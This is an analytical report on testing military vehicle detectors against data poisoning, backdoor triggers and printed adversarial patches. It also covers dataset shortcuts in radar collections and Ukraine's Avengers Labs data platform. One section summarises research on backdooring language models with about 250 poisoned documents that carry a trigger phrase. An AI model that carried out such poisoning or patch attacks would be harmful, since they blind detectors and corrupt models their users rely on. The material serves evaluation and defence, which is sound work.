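Small samples make it especially hard to tell how many errors the patch adds to those the detector makes anyway. Suppose the detector reports a truck in 39 of the 150 clean images and in 43 of the same images with the patch. Suppose also that 12 images changed to "truck" when the tester added the patch and 8 changed from "truck" to another result. A fair coin tossed 20 times would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time, so the tester can't tell whether the patch did anything.

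Suppose instead that the attack fails on all 150 images. The true ASR could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 150 failures in a row is (1 − p)^150, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 2%. The tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the ASR is below about 2%. When every attempt fails, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. To show with the same confidence that the ASR is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts if none succeeded, or about 4,700 if one did.

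| Attacked images | Margin of error if the ASR is 28.9% | Upper bound on the ASR if no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 points | 9.5% |
| 150 | ±7 points | 2.0% |
| 600 | ±4 points | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | ±2 points | 0.1% |

A bound of 2% is often good enough. A tank crew gains little from a patch that hides the tank once in fifty images, especially because a drone records many images in a row. A tester who knows the trigger can therefore rule out a useful backdoor with a fairly small test, at least in the conditions that the images cover. The tighter bound matters when a single error has severe consequences or the system processes very many images, since an ASR of 1% means 1,000 errors in 100,000 attacked images.

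The bound applies only to the trigger that the tester tried. If an attacker has planted a backdoor that responds to a red triangle, 3,000 images with a chessboard on them may not reveal it. More test images can't solve this problem, because the tester doesn't know which trigger to add to them.

The calculations also assume that the images are independent, but military images often come in sequences. If the 150 images were 30 groups of five nearly identical frames, they would carry about as much information as 30 separate images, and the margin of error would be about 16 points.

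Finally, the interval describes one trained detector. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the images, so a second detector trained on the same poisoned data could have a noticeably different ASR. A small dataset makes this variation easier to measure, because retraining a detector on some 1,200 images takes little computing power. Testers can therefore repeat the training ten times for each setting and report the spread in ASR.

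### What happens when poisoned images are rare?

The poisoning rates in the MilCivVeh experiment are far higher than those in much of the literature on image classifiers. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of backdoor triggers, used rates of 0.5% to 2%, partly because higher rates can be unrealistic given how much data modern systems need. Even those rates may be too high for datasets collected from the web. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of datasets such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the datasets linked to.

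Small datasets can't represent rates like these. A poisoning rate of 0.1% means 5,000 images in a dataset of 5 million but only one or two in MilCivVeh, where the result would depend heavily on which images were poisoned. A rate of 0.01% can't be represented in MilCivVeh at all, because it amounts to less than a fifth of an image.

In the tank example, most alarms were false because poisoned images were rare. Liezenga and colleagues tested their own detection method on a collection that contained every image twice, once clean and once with a patch, so half the images were poisoned. The method did well. Such a test is a sensible way to compare methods, but it gives little indication of how many alarms would be correct in practice.

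Suppose a method flags 95% of poisoned images and 5% of clean ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

correct alarms ÷ all alarms = (0.95 × r) ÷ (0.95 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r))

where r is the poisoning rate. If half the images are poisoned, 95% of the alarms are correct. If 0.1% are poisoned, only about 2% are. In the dataset of 5 million images, the method would catch 4,750 of the 5,000 poisoned ones, but it would also flag 249,750 clean ones.

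In a set the size of MilCivVeh with one poisoned image, the same method would raise about 74 alarms. At ten seconds each, a person could check them in a quarter of an hour, but the 254,500 alarms in the large dataset would take about 700 hours. A pilot study on a small dataset can therefore easily give the impression that manual checking is enough to deal with the false alarms.

Manual checking may also fail. A colourful square in the corner of an image is easy to spot, but some attacks keep the labels correct and change the images too slightly for people to see. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images.

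The defender could skip the inspection and delete every flagged image. Losing 5% of the clean images would do little harm to a dataset of 5 million, although it might hurt if the method tended to flag rare vehicles. But the method would miss 5% of the poisoned images, and those 250 images would stay in the training set. Whether that is tolerable depends on how attacks scale with the size of the dataset.

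If 0.1% of the images are poisoned, the method must flag fewer than about one in 1,000 clean images for half its alarms to be correct. To verify such a low false-alarm rate, testers need roughly 3,000 clean images without a single false alarm, for the same reason as with the ASR. MilCivVeh has fewer than half that many images in total, so a military dataset of its size can't show whether a detection method is ready for use on large collections.

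### Does the number or the share of poisoned images matter?

With 1,200 training images, a poisoning rate of 30% means 360 poisoned images. If the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned images, an attacker would have to alter 1.5 million images in a dataset of 5 million, which is hardly feasible. But if it depends on the number, 360 may still be enough, even though they would make up less than 0.01% of the data. We can't tell from an experiment on a single dataset which of the two matters, because the number and the share rise together.

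The most thorough experiments on this question use language models. They are reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used more text for larger models, as developers normally do, so the largest models learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

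They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or word fragments). The goal was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They trained each combination of model, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, producing 72 models.

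The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, more than twenty times their share of the largest model's (0.00016%), but the backdoor was about equally strong in both.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models on smaller datasets, which is closer to what Liezenga and colleagues did with their detectors. In one experiment, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, it took 50 to 90 poisoned ones to push the ASR above 80%. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

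They also fitted a formula to these results, in which n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^b)

To keep the ASR constant as n grows, b only has to rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned ones. The formula is useful for the trend but not for exact numbers. It predicts an ASR of 80% with about 32 poisoned examples in 1,000, fewer than the experiments needed, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation.

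A plausible explanation is that clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo the model's response to it. Each poisoned example strengthens the link between the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues suggest that what matters is how many training steps include poisoned data.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained, though. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors and in some experiments almost removed them. The researchers tested only simple behaviours, and they don't claim to have shown an attack that would survive all the training a commercial model goes through.

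### Does this carry over to images?

Decent evidence shows that, for some image models, an attack that works on a small dataset also works on a much larger one. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested models that learn to match images with text. An attack using 300 poisoned images worked equally well with 50,000 training images and with 3 million. With 75 poisoned images, the attack worked with up to a million training images but weakened beyond that. This suggests that adding clean data weakens an attack, but that a few hundred poisoned images are more than enough for datasets of this size.

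A small number of poisoned examples can also backdoor an ordinary image classifier. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), 50 poisoned images gave an ASR of 91.8% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, when the classifier had no defence. Using 500 raised it only to 98.4%. With each of three defences in place, the ASR stayed below 35% even with 500 poisoned images.

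*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* kept the poisoning rate at 1%, varied the size of the training set, and found no consistent trend in how often the attacks succeeded. This is evidence against a simple rule, because success should have stayed about the same if only the share of poisoned images mattered, and risen with the size of the dataset if only their number did. Most of these attacks were designed to make a model misclassify one particular image, so the results may not tell us much about backdoors. But they do show that testers can't compare results from datasets of different sizes by the poisoning rate alone, which is how Liezenga and colleagues compare MilCivVeh with COCO. At a poisoning rate of 30%, COCO's roughly 118,000 training images would include about 35,000 poisoned ones, a hundred times as many as MilCivVeh.

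None of these studies varied the number of poisoned images separately from their share of the training data for an object detector. I would be surprised if detectors followed a completely different rule, but they could need many more poisoned images.

 Detectors have to learn more from each poisoned example, and objects in the same image can differ greatly in size and position.

Wrong labels and triggers probably scale differently with the size of a dataset, which complicates the MilCivVeh results. Clean images of tanks contradict images of tanks labeled as trucks, so the damage from wrong labels should depend on their share of the dataset. Clean images don't contradict a trigger in the same way, so a backdoor should depend more on the number of poisoned images. If wrong labels caused most of the errors on MilCivVeh, the same 360 images in a dataset of 5 million would barely affect how well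 a model recognizes tanks without a patch. They might still create a backdoor, which would be much harder to notice because the F1 score on clean images would hardly change.

This weakens the argument that the attack is impractical because it needs a lot of poisoned data and does visible damage. Liezenga and colleagues are right about detectors trained on a thousand or so images, where a few hundred poisoned images are a large share and an inspector would soon find them. The argument doesn't extend to a pretrained model that someone else trained on millions of web images.

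A small dataset can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or their share, because it can't combine a large number with a small share. Testers could do so with a large civilian dataset such as COCO. They would train detectors on 1,500, 15,000 and 100,000 images, put 100, 300 or 1,000 poisoned images into each set, and add a control with the same wrong labels but no patch. If 300 poisoned images produced a similar ASR in all three sets, a military tester could use a small dataset to estimate how many an attacker needs, and would have good reason to report the number as well as the percentage.

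## How does an unrepresentative dataset mislead a security test?

An unrepresentative dataset can hide what a model has learned. A classifier with 99% accuracy may be recognising the field where a tank stood rather than the tank. If so, a tester who puts a patch on the tank will learn little from the result. The best-documented example is MSTAR, the American radar dataset from the 1990s.

### Recognising the field instead of the tank

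Radar engineers call the reflections from the ground and plants around a vehicle "clutter". Clutter shouldn't help a network tell a T-62 from a T-72, but in MSTAR the training and test images of a vehicle have almost the same clutter. A plausible explanation is that each vehicle stayed on its own spot while the aircraft recorded it from both angles, although the details of the recordings aren't public. A network could then learn which patch of grass belongs to which vehicle. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which predicts the label but has nothing to do with the object.

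One way to test for a shortcut is to delete the vehicles and train a network on what is left. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2018 and got more than 40% accuracy, where guessing among ten vehicle types would give 10%. Shaya repeated the test with ConvNeXt, a more modern network, cropping the images to 128 by 128 pixels and setting the central 96 by 96, which contain the vehicle, to zero. This left only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide, but accuracy averaged 73.3% over three training runs. It averaged 74.9% with a smaller hole of 64 by 64 pixels, so the cues aren't confined to the ground right next to the vehicle.

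Another way to measure how much a network relies on clutter is to train it on complete images and then delete parts of the test images. Shaya reports that Belloni and colleagues found that the accuracy of such a network dropped from 98% to 33% without the clutter and to 27% without the vehicle. The network relied on the clutter almost as much as on the vehicle, although some of the drop may have come from the deletion itself, because the network had never seen an image with a blank background. When Shaya trained ConvNeXt on the vehicles alone, it reached 98.5%, compared with 99.1% for complete images. The vehicle therefore contains enough information for a high score, but training on complete images does not force a network to rely on the vehicle alone.

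Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* that two older networks became less accurate as the images included more background. The two results differ on whether background slightly helps or hurts the score on MSTAR, but in both cases the network uses it.

### How much of the score comes from the clutter?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the clutter's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. Here the players are three regions of the image: the vehicle (V), its radar shadow (S) and the clutter (C). Li and colleagues computed the network's score for the correct vehicle type with every combination of regions and replaced the missing ones with faint noise.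 The clutter's value is the average amount it adds to the score, over all orders in which one could add the three regions:

clutter's value = ⅓ × [score(C) − score(none)] + ⅙ × [score(V, C) − score(V)] + ⅙ × [score(S, C) − score(S)] + ⅓ × [score(V, S, C) − score(V, S)]

Suppose the scores are 0 for none, 3 for the clutter (C), 4 for the vehicle (V), 1 for the shadow (S), 8 for V and C, 5 for S and C, 6 for V and S, and 11 for all three. The clutter's value is then 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 1.67 = 4. The same calculation gives 5 for the vehicle and 2 for the shadow, so the clutter accounts for 4 of the 11 points, or 36%.

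In the eight networks that Li and colleagues tested, the clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the largest share, a small version of ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%. Anyone who chose among these networks by their accuracy on MSTAR would have picked the one that relied most on the clutter.

Part of the reason is that the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness varies by vehicle type, and follows the same pattern in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter so that this ratio no longer revealed the type, the clutter's share fell. But the larger networks still used the clutter's texture, so evening out the brightness isn't enough to remove the shortcut.

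### Does a larger and more varied dataset solve the problem?

ATRNet-STAR, MSTAR's intended successor, covers five kinds of scene instead of a grass field, but Shaya found the same shortcut there. With the vehicle removed from the image, ConvNeXt still picked the right one of 40 vehicle models 63.3% of the time, where guessing would give 2.5%. It reached 87.3% with the vehicle alone and 90.8% with the complete image. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR aren't centred, so the position of the hole left by removing the vehicle could have been a clue, but a network Shaya trained on that position alone was right only 5.2% of the time.

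The random official split probably explains much of this. It puts 30% of the images into the test set, but every view exists in at least four versions. For a test image with three other versions, the chance that all three are also in the test set is 0.3³, or 2.7%. About 97% of test images therefore have at least one other version in the training set, showing the same vehicle on the same ground from the same direction. Shaya trained on fewer than half of the training images, which lowers this share, but most test images would still have had another version among the images used.

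Liu and colleagues also tested splits in which one condition differs between training and testing. The table compares two classifiers and a detector. SARATR-X is a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. The detector's score is its mean average precision (mAP) at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Split | Training → test | ConvNeXt (%) | SARATR-X (%) | YOLOv10 detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
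| Random | Same conditions | 96.0 | 96.4 | 91.7 |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil → city, factory and woodland | 16.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |
| Depression angle | 15° → 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| Direction | 0–60° → 60–360° | 21.1 | 26.4 | 19.2 |
| Frequency band | X → Ku | 88.4 | 89.2 | 74.5 |
| Polarisation | One → the other three | 83.1 | 84.6 | 59.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that changes in angle matter more than changes in band or polarisation. That may be true, but the test images in the band and polarisation splits still show the same vehicles on the same ground from the same directions as the training images. The shortcut still works there, which may partly explain why the scores stay high.

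Shaya repeated the scene split with the background controls. ConvNeXt scored 96.8% on held-out images from the two scenes it had trained on but only 22.8% on new scenes. With the background alone, it scored 75.6% on the old scenes and 6.9% on the new ones, so the background cues it had learned were useful in the training scenes but misleading elsewhere. Training and testing on the vehicles alone raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%. That is still low, so reliance on the background explains only part of the drop. Trees and buildings also hide parts of the vehicles in the new scenes.

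Pretraining on more radar images didn't reduce the network's use of the background. SARATR-X, which had this pretraining, was about as accurate as ConvNeXt on complete images. With the vehicle removed, it was four to six percentage points more accurate on both datasets, which means that it extracted more from the background. Shaya tested only one such network, with one training procedure, so other pretrained models could behave differently.

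### Unseen angles and missing vehicle types

An operator can choose a drone's height, which changes the sensor's depression angle, the angle at which it points down. To measure how networks perform at angles missing from their training data, Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles and tested each network on the remaining angles. Each network was trained on 230 images per vehicle model, so that adding an angle didn't add data.

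Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°, compared with 71% to 89% at the training angles. Training on more angles didn't help when the total number of images stayed the same. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one that split its images between 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because half of its images came from 15°, the less useful angle. The result might be different with much more data at each angle.

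A dataset usually shows some vehicles from every angle and others from only one. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle models at both 15° and 60°, and of ten other models at 15° only. At 60°, the network recognised 9.0% of the images of those ten models, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 models had training images at 60°. The unevenly trained network assigned 89.5% of the ten models' images to one of the 30 models it had seen at that angle, apparently because it had learned to associate steep views with those 30. A military user would see a system that works well at 60° for most vehicles and misidentifies the rest.

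### What this does to a security test

None of these studies attacked a network that relied on a shortcut, so the consequences for a security test are inference.

Most obviously, an unrepresentative dataset makes the clean score too high. A developer who splits ATRNet-STAR at random would report 96%, and a tester who used that as the baseline would not know that moving to a new site could lower the score more than most attacks do. Comparing a poisoned model with an otherwise identical clean one is safer, since both would have learned the same shortcut, but it only shows the effect of the poison at the original site.

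The attack success rate is also hard to interpret if the model partly ignores the vehicle. In Belloni and colleagues' experiment, the network was still right 27% of the time with the vehicle deleted, so a patch that hid the vehicle completely would appear to fail on roughly a quarter of the images. Li and colleagues note that for some vehicle types, deleting the vehicle made no difference to Belloni's results. If the T-62 were one of these types, every patch on it would seem harmless. On unfamiliar ground, the network would have to rely on the vehicle, and the same patch might work.

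An unrepresentative dataset can also make attacks look more effective than they are. If a dataset has no images of a T-62 at a steep angle, the network will probably misclassify the tank at that angle with or without a patch, and a careless tester would count those mistakes as successful attacks.

Shortcuts also create a weakness that a patch test won't reveal. Shaya cites a study in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60% when the researchers swapped the background clutter in the test images. An opponent could have a similar effect by parking its vehicles in different surroundings.

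Defences that rely on verified clean images have the same problem. If those images all come from one site, the defence learns that normal images contain that site's grass. Suppose it flags 5% of clean images there and 40% at a new site, where the soil is darker. Users would soon raise the threshold or switch the defence off, and a test at the first site would not have revealed the higher false-alarm rate.

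### Viewpoint, size and weather

The most thorough evidence on aerial photographs comes from the American research organisation RAND. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared four versions of the same detector. One version, trained only on COCO's everyday photographs, had a mean average precision (mAP) of zero on overhead images of cars, while another, trained further on such images, reached 45%. A patch test on the first version would be pointless, because that detector makes no correct detections for the patch to suppress.

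A patch's size matters just as much. In one digital example, a patch lost all effect when Hartnett and colleagues shrank it to 89.5% of its original size, and also when they resized the image around it instead. The patches were implausibly large to begin with. In the satellite images used to compute some of them, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres wide. The printed version was 1.2 metres wide. A tester who measures size only in pixels can easily report a successful attack that would need a patch several times as long as a tank.

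Weather lowers a detector's score even without an attack, which changes how harmful an attack looks. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added simulated snow, rain, fog and other effects to aerial images of cars. Without a patch, the effects lowered the detector's mAP from 56% to 34%. With an optimised patch on the roof, mAP was 6% in the original images and 7% in the altered ones. The patch therefore lowered mAP by 50 points in the original images but only 27 in the altered ones, although the detector was nearly useless in both. The simulated effects are cruder than real weather, but real fog would distort the comparison in the same way.

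### Do printed patches work as well as digital ones?

Patches that fool a detector in digital images often fail when printed, and the best digital patch may not be the best printed one. Hartnett and colleagues printed patches designed to produce false detections and distract the detector from real vehicles. They fixed the patches to the roof of a Jeep or laid them on the ground, then filmed the Jeep in the Californian desert from a drone, mostly at a height of about 120 metres. In 22 videos, they couldn't find any frame in which a patch worked as intended.

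The researchers then looked for the cause of the failure. When they photographed the printed patches up close with a phone, the detector reported objects that weren't there, so printing hadn't ruined the patches. Pasting a patch digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the desert wasn't the problem either. The most likely cause was that the patches appeared at a different size in the drone's camera than they had on the computer. The researchers had prepared only one of the eight patches for changes in size, so an opponent who took more care might do better. The trial shows that success in a digital test doesn't guarantee success in the field, but it only weakly supports their broader conclusion that patches pose no serious threat to overhead detectors.

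Woo and Lee prepared their patches for changes in size, angle and lighting. They compared a patch on a car's roof with strips laid around the car. In the digital test, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 86% on average, against 73% for the roof patch. In the physical tests, from heights of about 40 and 60 metres, the roof patch mostly worked better. On a side street, it cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips cut it to 43% in one case and 75% in another. Strips are easy to misplace and their position relative to the car changes with the viewpoint, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

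The table with these physical results cites *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), which used the same measure, so the measurements may come from that paper and be five years old. They also don't show how many cars the detector missed. If its confidence in a car fell from 0.9 to about 0.31 (34% of 0.9), it would miss the car at a threshold of 0.5 but find it at 0.25.

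Covering a car's roof with anything also makes the car harder to recognise. Woo and Lee attribute the drop in detection mainly to their optimised patterns, but their own control casts doubt on this. In the digital test, a random pattern on the roof lowered the mAP by 36 points, from 56% to 20%, while the optimised patch lowered it by 50. Average confidence supports their explanation better, since the random pattern lowered it by only 29%. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared every patch with a control of the same size and also found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having an object on the roof at all. After they subtracted the control, the attack success rate was no higher than 2.6% for any detector.

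Shrestha and colleagues tried to make their digital test realistic from the start. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their printer could reproduce, limited the patch to the size of a flat panel, and removed details too fine for the camera. The last step follows from a simple formula:

patch elements per image pixel = elements across the patch × ground covered by one pixel ÷ width of the patch

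If a patch has 256 elements across two metres and each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, each pixel spans about 256 × 0.056 ÷ 2 = 7.2 elements in each direction. The camera averages these elements together, so a finely patterned patch turns into a blur.

The printed patches showed no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. The test's upper limit for the physical success rate was 13.3%. About 21 independent attempts that all failed would give the same limit at 95% confidence.

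Printed patches can probably weaken a detector at heights of 40 to 60 metres, but there is little evidence that they work from much higher up. None of these trials used a military vehicle or a military detector. Until somebody runs such a trial, a digital test is useful for finding attacks worth printing, but its success rate shouldn't be used to predict how well they will work in the field.

### How can testers find a mismatch?

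The easiest check is the background-only control. For every result, Shaya recommends also reporting the accuracy with only the background and with only the target, which takes two extra training runs. For the tank detector, the testers could cut out each labelled object, fill the hole with a uniform colour and train a classifier on the surroundings. The holes should all be the same size, because otherwise the classifier could recognise a tank by the size of its hole. I expect many collections of web photographs to fail this check, as tanks tend to appear on training grounds and cars on streets. However, the control can't reveal a shortcut on the vehicle itself, such as a number painted on the only T-62 in the dataset.

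Patches need their own control, a random pattern of the same size in the same place. In a physical trial, testers should print this pattern on the same material as the patch and film both on the same flights.

Testers can measure how much a score depends on familiar surroundings by splitting the data by site and date. They keep all images from one site out of the training set, measure the clean score and the attack success rate on those images, and compare both with the results of a random split. They can split by date to check for dependence on one day's light, weather and parked vehicles in the background. All frames from one flight, and all versions of one radar view, should stay on the same side of the split. Splitting by site requires data from several sites, which small datasets often lack. Most of MSTAR's public images come from a single location, so testers can't use them to measure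 how a classifier would do elsewhere.

Finally, testers can list the conditions the dataset covers and count the images for each. The table does this for five of the ten standard MSTAR types, using Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's counts for each depression angle.

| Vehicle | Individual vehicles | 17° (training) | 15° (test) | 30° (test) | 45° (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 3 | 691 | 582 | 0 | 0 |
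| T-62 tank | 1 | 299 | 273 | 0 | 0 |
| 2S1 howitzer | 1 | 299 | 274 | 288 | 288 |
| BRDM-2 armoured car | 1 | 298 | 274 | 287 | 287 |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 299 | 274 | 288 | 303 |

These data could not support a claim that a classifier recognises tanks from steep angles, however high its overall accuracy. The same kind of table should cover the ground, season, weather, time of day and distance. For ATRNet-STAR, it would show that most recordings took place between 8 pm and 2 am and none in rain or snow. A security test also needs columns for the attack, such as the width of the patch in metres and in pixels, and whether it was printed or pasted into the image.

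Such a table can also be used after the test. A radar system's operators always know the angle at which it recorded an image. Shaya suggests comparing this angle with the nearest one available for each candidate vehicle, and passing the image to a human analyst if the gap is large.

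## Can data-sharing agreements supply the missing data?

Ukraine has large quantities of recent footage of an opponent's vehicles, which other armies lack, and it now lets selected outsiders train AI models on it. The footage stays on Ukraine's own platform, Avengers Labs. This arrangement suits a company that wants a better detector, but may not work for a security tester, who has to alter the training data, retrain the model many times and publish results that others can check.

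Avengers Labs is an example of a secure data environment, in which outsiders run their models on the data owner's computers without receiving a copy of the data.

### What does Avengers Labs contain?

*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a dataset of 5 million annotated frames. Most come from DELTA, the system that Ukrainian forces use to follow events on the battlefield. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones, and the ministry keeps adding more frames. The UK government's announcement *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* mentions infrared sensors as well as daylight cameras, so the platform also has the thermal images that the main public datasets lack.

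Some press reports give the figure as 5 million videos instead of frames. At 25 frames per second, 5 million consecutive frames last about 56 hours, whereas 5 million ten-second clips would last about 19 months. The press figure may also include raw footage, so the ministry's number is safer to use for labelled data.

The frames probably aren't consecutive. When Ukraine announced the platform in March 2026, then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov spoke of millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. If there were 50,000 flights, 5 million frames would average 100 per flight. Even if each flight counted as only one example, the dataset would be more than thirty times as large as MilCivVeh, TNO's collection of 1,456 web images.

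A dataset of this size would allow experiments that are impossible with small ones. A poisoning rate of 0.01% would mean 500 altered images, so testers could find out whether a backdoor in a detector depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share. Measuring the false-alarm rate of a detection method takes a few thousand clean images, and testers would have far more than that.

The ministry reports that a detection system trained on the data processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry doesn't give a false-alarm rate or explain how it counted the targets the system missed. If it counted only targets that a person had spotted, the best-hidden vehicles are missing from the calculation. The 70% also doesn't measure security, because it is a score on ordinary images.

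### Who gets access, and on what terms?

The legal basis is Resolution No. 310, which the Ukrainian cabinet adopted on 12 March 2026. The law firm Asters describes it as the procedure for an experimental project on military AI products. Applicants must not own businesses in Russia, have owners or managers with ties to Russia, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. Companies that pass the check sign a licensing agreement with the ministry.

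More than 30 Ukrainian companies already train models on the platform, and three products built with it are in use at the front, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). The article also gives the fullest account of the British terms. Britain's Ministry of Defence selects up to 12 companies in a competition, and their proposals have to satisfy both countries' ministries. The companies then have to wait for Ukrainian export-control clearance. They can train and test models on the platform but can't download the data or access it directly. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases it with a delay to avoid putting its soldiers at further risk.

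The two governments signed the agreement on 24 August 2026 and announced the competition a month later. Press reports in mid-November still described the companies' access as upcoming. A tester who wants to use the platform should probably allow several months for the paperwork.

None of the announced projects is a security test. The first competition is about drones that keep working with poor communications or satellite navigation. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source as saying that Britain is also considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Three British start-ups were involved in pilot projects from the beginning, and the first pilot uses buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at a defence site. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London,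 doubts that the Ukrainian data would improve such sensors but expects the data to be useful elsewhere, above all against drones, according to Qubit's *Ukrán háborús adatokat vásárol a brit védelmi minisztérium* (2026).

### Who owns the trained models?

The developers probably own the models they train on Ukraine's data. Ukraine provides the data for free, but companies must give its armed forces licences for any software they develop with it, according to a New York Times report summarised in UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*. Ukraine would probably not need a licence if it owned the software. Companies can also take the trained model off the platform and load it onto the computer of an aerial, ground or naval drone. *Шесть миллионов кадров* (2026), from the Russian outlet Ukraina.ru, which is hostile to the project, also reports that developers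 upload their own network design and come away with the trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

The parties could still disagree about what a licence covers. The published summaries don't specify whether it includes later versions of the software, or whether Ukraine may pass the software on to others. A company that spent years on its network before training it on Ukrainian data would want to know how much of that work it has to share.

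A tester might not produce a model worth owning, but if it developed a method for finding poisoned images, the licence would give that method to Ukraine's forces, which seems a fair exchange. Terms for the test results are harder to settle, because a report that a common type of detector misses tanks with a certain pattern on them would help Ukraine fix its detectors, but Russia could use it too. Ukraine would therefore have good reasons to demand a say over publication.

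### Was Britain the first partner?

Britain seems to have been the first foreign country to get access to the platform, but Ukraine had already promised battlefield data to German partners. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in April 2026, four months before the British agreement, Ukraine announced that these partners would get data from DELTA and other military systems to train AI models. *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (ASDNews, 2025) describes an earlier British deal, from June 2025, to supply British manufacturers with technology datasets from the front.

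*Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before the new agreement, but had not let another country use the infrastructure on which it trains its models. This describes the agreement better than the British defence secretary's phrase, "world-first access to real battlefield data".

The announcement promised German partners access to the data but did not specify whether they would receive copies or only use a platform. If they received copies, they could alter and inspect the data on their own computers, subject to any conditions Ukraine set. If they only got access to a platform, they would face the same restrictions as the British.

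Denmark followed in November, when the Danish Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Defence signed the access agreement, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*. This suggests that Ukraine will admit organisations other than arms companies, which would help a research institute that wanted to run security tests.

### What other sharing schemes exist?

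Ukraine has a second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, run by the government's defence technology cluster, Brave1. It opened in January 2026 with the American software company Palantir as a partner and focused at first on aerial targets, to help developers of interceptor drones. Its relation to Avengers Labs is unclear. Ukraina.ru describes Avengers Labs as a closed computing environment attached to the Dataroom's storage, whereas the Ukrainian ministry attributes Avengers Labs to the team behind DELTA and doesn't mention the Dataroom in its announcement. Until the ministry clarifies this, it would be rash to count the two as separate datasets, because a result from one might not be an independent check on a result from the other.

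Russian state media reported in October 2026 that Russia had its own platform. The report is weak evidence of what the platform contains or whether it works. Russia certainly collects war data for AI, but according to UNIAN's summary, nobody outside the country knows how it handles the data or whether it shares them with Iran, China or North Korea.

NATO's known projects with Ukraine have produced finished models. According to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), one predicts Russian drone attacks and another helps plan artillery operations. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI, but a strategy doesn't oblige any member to contribute images.

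The United States has gone further with two close allies, Australia and Britain. In a trial in England in April 2023, teams from the three countries ran jointly developed models on drones to find military vehicles, exchanged models and retrained them during the flights. The trial shows that governments can share models and data when they want to, but such exchanges don't by themselves give outside testers access to either.

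The European Union's best documented case is STORE, which keeps its frames within the consortium. The partners can presumably look at every frame, unlike companies on Avengers Labs.

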